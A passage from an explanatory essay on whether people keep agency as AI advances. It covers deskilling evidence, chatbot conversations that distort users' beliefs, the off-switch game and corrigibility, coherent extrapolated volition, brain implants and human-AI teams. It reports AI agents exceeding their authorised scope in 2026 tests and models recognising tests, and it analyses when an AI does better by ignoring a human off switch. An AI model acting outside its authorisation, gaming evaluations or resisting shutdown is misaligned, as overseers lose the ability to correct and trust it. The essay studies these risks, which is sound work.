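These reasons differ in strength. People have often made enormous sacrifices to change how they are governed, so the need for such sacrifices would delay a recovery more than rule it out. People can also relearn lost skills if they have time, teachers and records. The machines' refusal is the most serious obstacle, but it assumes that they already hold power and want to keep it. The model includes neither assumption. It describes what a loss of collective agency would look like and how to track it, but does not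 predict that it will happen.

It also assumes that an observer can tell whose agreement settles a matter. This is easy for a committee with a voting rule, but much harder for a ministry where an official signs whatever the software recommends. The official is part of the decisive coalition on paper, but perhaps not in practice.

Boudreaux therefore suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. The override rate alone doesn't show whether people are catching the software's mistakes. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the officials in each of two offices override 20 in total. Officials in the first office override the 20 wrong ones. Those in the second choose at random, so on average they catch fewer than one mistake and spoil about 20 good decisions.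 Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but only the first is supervising its software. To tell them apart, somebody has to know independently which recommendations were wrong.

Machines can act too fast for people to use the authority they still hold. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which AI took the role of strategist. The results suggest that AI agents could trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation can spiral towards conflict. The paper warns that human decision-makers may become "helpless observers" at that speed. A general with the legal right to stop the exchange would still need time to understand it first.

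### Whether people lose skills when they use AI

Medicine has some of the best evidence on skills, because hospitals were already recording how well doctors performed. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall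 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

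A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
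|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors' loss might be a temporary change in habits that wears off once they stop using AI.

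The Norwegian trial could still have missed a modest loss, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Neither study included doctors who trained with AI from their first day. The Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

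AI also helps doctors find adenomas they would otherwise miss during colonoscopies. *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 medical review, cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms and reduced the rate of missed adenomas by 55%. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, doctors using AI found adenomas in 59.1% of patients, compared with 46.6% without it. The improvement was significant for experts but not for less experienced doctors, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern.

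A rough calculation combines the gain with the possible loss. If AI raised the Polish doctors' original rate of 28.4% by a fifth, they would find adenomas in about 34% of examinations with it, against 22.4% without it. They would have to use AI in just over half of all examinations to bring their average back to 28.4%. If they used it more than that, patients as a group would be better off but would depend on the software working.

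People can lose a skill without losing agency. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they want using satellite navigation. That seems right for one traveller, but a society that wants to be able to recover from losing its satellites has a reason to keep a few people who can navigate by the stars.

### What people hand over in conversation

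The same paper contains the largest study so far of how people give up their judgement to a chatbot. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They could rarely see what users did next, so they mostly measured the *potential* for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

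Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

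In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude for complete romantic messages, and Claude wrote them and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

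In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values or made value judgements that did not reflect them, but not when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Training models to please users in the short term might therefore encourage behaviour that users later regret. The researchers tested one preference model (a model that scores answers during training) and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour.

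Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. The researchers also studied only one company's chatbot, assessed each conversation in isolation, and used Claude models to judge Claude. Those models' ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

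Whether people hand over a decision depends partly on how readily an AI assistant takes it. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies by deducting points from ten. Average scores were low to moderate.

| What the assistant should do | Mean score |
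|---|---|
| Respect an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Leave an important life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to act as a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

When users asked models to make important decisions for them, the models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Scores on this measure varied widely by developer, with Anthropic's models averaging 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining close personal or professional relationships, but its newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

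Some of the marking is debatable. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and a tired adult may want just the answer. In a check with 468 human raters, the AI marker agreed with the raters' average more than the raters agreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking. The tests consist of single messages in English, and developers have since released newer models.

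### Research that machines lead

AI companies are handing over some of their own research to AI systems, including work on the next generation of AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

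OpenAI said the same month, in "Research acceleration", that it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. This figure excludes tasks the agents failed, so it does not measure how often they could finish a task unaided.

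Both companies are measuring who does the work, which is different from who can stop or redirect it. Humans could still control a laboratory in which Claude led 90% of projects if managers understood the results and regularly cancelled projects because of them. They might lack control even if Claude led only 10%, if those projects determined what everyone else worked on. Agenda control would be especially hard to notice in a laboratory, because a research manager who chooses among ten proposed experiments rarely learns what was left off the list.

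Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency in many ways, since he can now write apps and build simulations he never expected to be able to make. He sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

### Delegation that people can take back

People can take back a decision they have delegated to a machine if they notice that something is wrong, can withdraw the decision without the machine's agreement, and can do the work themselves or find someone else who can. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

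The Dutch government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with minimal human intervention. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, more than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. People outside the system could still force a response to its failures, so the Netherlands had not permanently lost control of its benefits, but the correction came too late to spare the families.

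A skill can become unrecoverable without anyone deciding to give it up. If a hospital switched off its detection software next month, it would still have doctors who learned to work without it. But suppose it keeps the software and each year replaces one in 30 of its original doctors with someone trained only with the software. After ten years, two-thirds of its doctors could still manage alone, and after thirty years none could. The hospital could then hire a teacher from elsewhere, unless other hospitals had also lost the skill.

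The power to withdraw a decision often lies outside the body that makes it. If a committee of five votes on its own membership, people cannot remove the machines once they hold three seats, unless at least one machine agrees. But a committee of only AI systems might be easy to remove if an elected assembly could dismiss it by a simple vote and had some way to learn what the committee was doing besides asking it.

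## Whether a less intelligent party can steer a more intelligent one

An assembly that can vote to dismiss a committee of AI systems controls them only if the dismissal would take effect. Systems far more intelligent than the assembly's members might persuade them never to hold the vote, or ensure that the result made no difference. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, so people debating the question have relied heavily on comparisons with existing relationships.

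### What the analogies prove

The most common comparison is with other apes. Vinge used chimpanzees, and Campanella (2024) writes of the danger that humanity will be "demoted to the status of gorillas". Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. So a more intelligent species can gain control over a less intelligent one without trying to. But gorillas did not create people, whereas developers choose what to train an AI system to do and can test it before release. The comparison fits best if developers have already lost control, but that is the conclusion it is meant to support.

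Delegation to experts is more encouraging. Economists call the person who delegates a *principal* and the person who acts for them an *agent*. Patients who know no medicine can still refuse an operation, consult another surgeon, or ask how many of the surgeon's patients died. Legislatures control central banks in similar ways.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation works because principals can monitor their agents, judge the results and dismiss them. An AI that understood people far better than they understood it could reverse this relationship. Rost adds that the usual checks would all fail together. If a legislature misses a central bank's mistake, a court or a newspaper may catch it, but none of them could catch the mistakes of a system whose reasoning no human could follow.

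People who delegate a task can sometimes manage without following the reasoning, because they can judge the results. They can see whether a bridge stands, for example, but this approach works badly for the goals that worried Christiano, where people can't easily measure success.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He expects capable AI agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, and wants developers to give them something like maternal instincts as well. He thinks most such systems would choose to keep the instinct, because a mother who doesn't want her baby to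 die doesn't want to stop caring about it. He also said he did not know how to build this, according to Entrepreneur.

A baby has some control over its mother, since its crying gets her out of bed, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Its crying works only because evolution shaped mothers to respond. Babies also grow up, usually with their parents' encouragement. According to a TechCentral.ie column, Hinton has used a similar pair to make the opposite point, suggesting that superintelligent AI could handle people as an adult handles a three-year-old, by offering the digital equivalent of sweets. The column also calls the maternal image sexist, though Hinton's argument would work equally well with a devoted father.

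### Obedience, care and rules

These comparisons involve different kinds of steering. People might get a superintelligence to obey them, get it to care about them, or set rules it had to act within.

A machine that obeys people gives them agency most directly, as long as they understand enough to know what to order, while one that cares about them guarantees only good treatment. Hinton says he wants AI mothers instead of AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". He counts this as an advantage, but people could not take power back from a guardian they couldn't dismiss, so they would fail the recovery test. Rost makes a similar point using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. A machine that cared about people's independence might hand decisions back to them,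 but it would still choose when to do so.

Rules can leave people with a great deal of agency even if they understand little of what happens under those rules, just as a referee doesn't have to play as well as the players. But *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, points out that licensing, liability and sanctions all depend on a state that can compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee and defeat any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into helping it.

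How far enforcement has to keep up is less clear. Sienicki and Sienicki define a *capability–control gap*:

*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever AI improves faster than control does, but they stress that this alone doesn't show that control has failed. Cars can outrun police officers on foot, yet speed limits mostly work because cars have number plates and drivers have addresses. The converse also holds. Control can fail with systems that are well short of superintelligence if people use them on a large enough scale or connect them to important decisions.

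### The off-switch game

In a 1951 broadcast, Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch.

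Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its choices are worth:

- **Acting without asking:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Deferring to someone who always judges correctly:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the person is the robot's best option because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn something from the person's choice, not because it has any special respect for people or a rule against resisting them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

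Now suppose the robot becomes certain that the action is worth +10, while the person still wrongly presses the switch one time in ten. Acting is worth 10, but deferring is worth only 9 on average, because the robot no longer learns anything from the person's decision and loses the action's value whenever the person makes a mistake.

The change comes before complete certainty. The table assumes the person is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad.

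| How often the person errs | Value of deferring when the robot is 60% sure the action is good | Robot does better alone once it is this sure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | Never |
| 1% | 5.86 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 94.7% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 82.4% |

When the robot is only 60% sure of its judgement, it gains by deferring even to someone who is wrong nearly a third of the time. But as machines surpassed people, they would probably become surer of their judgements and face questions on which people erred more often. Both changes would favour acting without human approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch. A superintelligence might have similar reason not to defer to adults.

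Their general result has the same structure. If the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

*Δ* = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

where *s* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot grows more certain, *σ*² shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. Any remaining chance that the person will overrule the robot then counts against deferring.

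If the robot is right to be certain, the person is better off when it ignores the switch, receiving 10 instead of an average of 9. Like a well-treated passenger, they have lost control and gained from it. But an off switch is most needed when a machine is overconfident, and an overconfident machine is also the least willing to leave the switch alone. If the robot is certain and the true odds are still 60 to 40, it will act anyway, with an average result of −2, when deferring to the person who errs one time in ten would have given 4.6.

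Designers could make a robot less confident in its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot more likely to accept correction but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Companies competing to sell capable systems would be tempted to make them more confident.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn the action's value only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn the value and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as one in which the person knows the action's value and the robot doesn't. So the robot has reason to defer to people because they know better than it does what they want. A system that could predict their wishes more accurately than they could would not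 have this reason to defer.

### Deference for its own sake

One reply is that a machine could value deference for its own sake, even if people had nothing to teach it. It would then be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it even when its other goals gave it reasons to resist.

In the example above, the robot that is certain loses 1 point by deferring. If it also values leaving the decision to the person at 2 points, it will defer. But if the action is worth 10,000 instead of 10, deferring loses it 1,000 points, and the extra 2 are too few to change its choice. The value it places on deference would therefore have to grow with the stakes, or deference would have to take priority over its other goals. A machine that always gave deference priority would let people make serious mistakes that it could foresee. That is a real drawback, but people would have little control if they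 could never make a serious mistake.

In early work, Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a machine that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason to remove the switch or to keep it working. Rost says it is still an open research question whether a system that can resist correction can be made to accept it.

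People may have few chances to learn by trial and error whether they can steer a more intelligent system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought, based partly on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that people will never be able to regain control of an unaligned superintelligence or change its goals once it is running. If so, they would have to get corrigibility right beforehand, using experiments on weaker systems that could not have resisted very effectively anyway.

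Even a perfectly corrigible system could leave people with little influence, because they might not know when to correct it. Rost therefore requires that using an override not depend on abilities its holders lack. If nobody ever has grounds to press an off switch, the power to press it is mostly formal, much like a constitutional monarch's power to refuse a bill.

### Steering by values settled in advance

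People might instead try to settle what a superintelligence should value before turning it on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, wanted to do this without letting programmers impose their own morality on everyone. His paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would honour his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

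Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would work this out from detailed knowledge of human minds. Yudkowsky identifies three difficulties. *Spread* means that someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and *muddle* means that they contradict one another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as they are now. The distance is short for Fred, who would accept box B as soon as somebody told him the diamond was in it. At the greatest distance, people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

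In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page about *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky said the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and would otherwise keep options open. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, it would consult a programmer or shut down. The procedure was also meant to be a starting point, so the system would replace itself with a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

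Yudkowsky argued against simply building an obedient machine because its user might ask for something fatal and tell it to stop arguing, and it would then comply. He also thought his proposal would keep humanity in charge of its destiny, without ever handing it to "an external god". Under the proposal, direct voting would take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

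In one sense, people guided in this way would still have influence, because the machine would act differently if they had different values. But a child influences its bedtime in that sense too, since its parents would choose a later one if it needed less sleep. Agency also requires that people can set aims and act on them. Suppose 90% of living people voted to stop a project that their extrapolated selves favoured. If the vote stopped it, people would be steering, and the extrapolation would be very good advice. If it didn't, they would be passengers, even though they would have chosen the project themselves had they known more.

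Under Yudkowsky's scheme, people would be more like passengers than drivers. Their present decisions carry some weight, but the predicted regret of their future selves can override them, and the machine calculates when people have become wise enough for their votes to bind it. He also considered a *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, which would give humanity one real decision and none after that. He was unsure whether people in the present should have a veto over the future, since Americans in 1800 would have found much of 2000 horrifying.

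The method also might not work. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, it would be difficult to implement, human values might never converge, and Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

### The case that intelligence matters less than institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this discussion misconceives AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They regard AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

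Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power more to tools than to raw intelligence. If they are right, comparing AI with unaided people is misleading, because people will have AI tools too. They also expect control to take familiar forms, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that draws up a hospital's staff rota doesn't need permission to move the hospital's money. Companies already limit even their cleverest accountants in this way without needing anyone cleverer to do it.

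They expect people to have time to build these controls, because AI changes society only after others have turned new methods into products and organisations have learned to use them. Electricity, for example, did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. The need for safety slows adoption further. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of practice against itself.

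Institutions can also respond when something goes wrong. After the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

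This is good evidence against a sudden loss of control through ordinary products, but weaker evidence about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and admit they don't know what would come after it. They think guessing would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

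Slow adoption of AI could also leave people as passengers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, recounts an interview in which Narayanan foresaw chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would keep their formal authority, but their effective influence would depend on whether they could recognise and refuse bad advice. Least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires, has a related weakness, because competition could push organisations to grant more. A hospital's rota system would be more useful if it could also pay for agency nurses, and a rival hospital might allow its system to do so.

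Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and lecturer at Stanford, is sceptical for other reasons. His scepticism doesn't depend on AI being weak, since he has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he said AI was about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens were to land tomorrow, and blamed science fiction for the fear. He objects to describing these systems as having intentions. He sees them as products that can do a lot of damage and need proper testing and reasonable controls, like a toy that a child might choke on.

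Kaplan's objection to talk of intentions is a problem for Hinton, whose proposal depends on machines having something like a mother's feelings. It is less of a problem for the off-switch argument, which assumes only a system that picks the option with the highest score. A chess program does not want to win in the way a person does, but it still defends its king. Kaplan's comparison with aliens is weaker, because companies are spending billions of dollars to build advanced AI, while none is trying to bring aliens here. He is also talking about extinction, whereas people could become passengers through products that have no intentions.

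Both sides can cite events from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. OpenAI paused some training, and Reuters reported in September that it had also shelved a planned release. Kaplan attributes the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, to a badly designed test and to "incompetence and negligence". He may be right that it needs no more sinister explanation, and the pauses show that developers could still stop. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and these failures happened before release. If negligence was the cause, then the kind of institution their argument relies on also failed.

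Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, reports that the leader of one laboratory said at an AI conference in Berkeley that the attack had made him substantially more worried about losing control. A friend at another company told Pariser that the laboratories had plans for control and alignment for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan for after that. Both remarks are anonymous, and people who attend such conferences probably worry more than most.

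One panel there opened with a scenario for 2027 in which AI agents write most of a laboratory's code, then run most of its experiments while people read summaries, and by the end of the year set the research agenda. Tests become unreliable because the models recognise them, and "reviewers stop saying no". Least privilege, the practice of giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, would not prevent this, because the reviewers would have granted every permission themselves.

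## Joining the machines, and the fate of people who do not

If people can't keep up with the machines they supervise, they could try to become faster and cleverer themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have both proposed doing this by connecting brains to AI. More radically, people could give up their biological brains and run as software. Some people will refuse both changes or be unable to afford them, and their prospects would depend on beings more capable than they are.

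### The case for merging

Kurzweil expects people to extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and planning, into cloud computers. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his prediction that human minds will grow "many millions-fold by 2045". AI would then be part of people, so its decisions would be theirs. But in the book he also predicts "stunning rates of progress" from cutting humans out of AI development, because computers work so much faster. If removing people speeds up the work, people who stay connected to it will slow it down.

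Musk's argument is more defensive. He founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and in 2019 he said its ultimate purpose was to secure humanity's future "relative to AI", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). He feared that people would otherwise be "left behind". Business Insider quoted him as saying that "we can actually go along for the ride" with a fast enough connection between brain and machine.

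Musk has also described a bolder aim than going along for the ride as a passenger. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he hopes for a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations do not have it to themselves. Implants would serve that aim only if users controlled the AI they connected to. If a company ran the AI on its own servers, it could change or withdraw part of its customers' minds.

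### What implants can do in 2026

A brain implant records electrical activity from nerve cells, and software translates the signals into cursor movements or words. Participants in current trials have paralysis or severe speech loss, and some have regained a great deal of personal agency.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and was running trials in four countries, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications. The 26th recipient, a former Vancouver police sergeant, had his operation in May. He uses the implant for email, texting and games, according to Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*. No health regulator has approved the device for general use.

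Neuralink's users can type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a different system that reached 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6% of words. Speech implants are faster. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the motor neurone disease ALS, used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, producing almost 2 million words at an average of 56 a minute.

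Engineers also measure these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, and several Neuralink participants have matched them. If each letter of English carries roughly one bit and a word has five letters, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 5 bits a second. So the best implants approach what healthy people do with their hands and voices, but do not go far beyond it.

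Musk's argument requires brain implants to go much further. In Ma (2024), *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, he describes the long-term goal as closer symbiosis with AI through much faster communication. Some progress in that direction looks likely. Neuralink is using more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants to improve its software (The News International, *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*). Its rival Paradromics claims over 200 bits a second on its own benchmark in *Think Fast*. That figure describes how much data the device can carry, not how quickly a person can decide what to send.

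The real limit may be how fast people can make decisions. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. They distinguish an "outer brain", which takes in sensory detail and manages movement, from an "inner brain", which reduces this to the few bits a person acts on. A summary by Paradromics gives a higher figure, 465 bits a second, for co-ordinating the joints, but people do most of that without thinking. At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person would express about 2 gigabytes of choices in 80 years.

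If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster connection would be idle most of the time while its user decided what to do. A gamer might gain from a shorter delay between deciding and shooting, but would not make many more decisions. None of the devices described here transmits images or half-formed ideas, but an implant that did might get around the limit, since the estimate measures what people express, not how rich their thoughts are.

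The most direct link between an implant and AI so far is a Neuralink prototype that lets one participant give instructions to the AI agent Grok. The company has published no detailed figures on the prototype's speed or reliability, according to CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). The implant could greatly help someone who cannot move or speak. But Grok receives the same kind of instruction it would get from a keyboard, so someone who can already type gains no extra influence over what it does.

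Kurzweil's proposal would add thinking power as well as a faster connection. But if a mind grew a million times larger, the original brain would be a millionth of it. The person would still be in control only if the added part took its aims from the original brain, and ensuring this would be much like the problem of controlling a separate superintelligence. Ashlee Vance, who has reported on Neuralink for eight years, says in *The Merge* that he cannot tell how fast either implants or AI will progress.

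### How much a person slows the work

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, and people must do a tenth of the work. If machines do the rest 1,000 times faster, their 900 days shrink to 0.9, but the people still need 100. The project then takes 100.9 days, which is about 10 times faster. If machines also did the people's share at that speed, it would take one day.

In general, if *h* is the share of the work that needs a person and machines speed up the rest by a factor *k*, the whole runs faster by a factor of

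*S* = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table keeps *k* at 1,000 and shows what would happen if an implant made people faster too.

| Share of work that needs a person | Person at normal speed | Person twice as fast | Person ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 92 |
| 1% | 91 | 167 | 503 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 667 | 910 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

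Even if a person thought ten times faster, the project in the first row would run at less than a tenth of the speed it could reach without them. Giving people less of the work speeds up a project just as much as making them faster. Competitors would therefore be tempted to do both, until people made only occasional decisions.

The calculation probably overstates the advantage of removing people. It assumes the machines wait while a person thinks, but they could often keep working and make corrections later. Experiments and construction also take time. If another 5% of the original work were physical steps that nobody could speed up, the project would run 6.6 times faster with people and 20 times faster without them. Removing people would then make it about 3 times faster, rather than 100 times.

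### Whether people add anything to a team

A slow human partner might still be worth having if the team made better decisions than the machine alone. Chess has the longest record of such teams. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working together could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

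That advantage disappeared as chess programs became so strong that a human partner now adds little in an ordinary game. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly all games between the leading players end in draws. These draws may mean that people have nothing left to contribute, or only that two sides playing almost perfectly will usually draw.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that combinations of people and AI usually did better than people alone. But on average, they did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams tended to do worse than the better of the two when making decisions, and they did better at creating content.

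The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested older systems, but a later trial with doctors fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, the cases were tidy summaries that someone had to write after examining the patients.

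*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the experiment tested whether AI could replace one human partner, and did not measure how much the remaining person contributed.

Together, these results suggest that people improve a team as long as they know something the machine does not. One such advantage, knowing what they themselves want, may last a long time. That would justify consulting them about aims, but not about every step.

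### Becoming software

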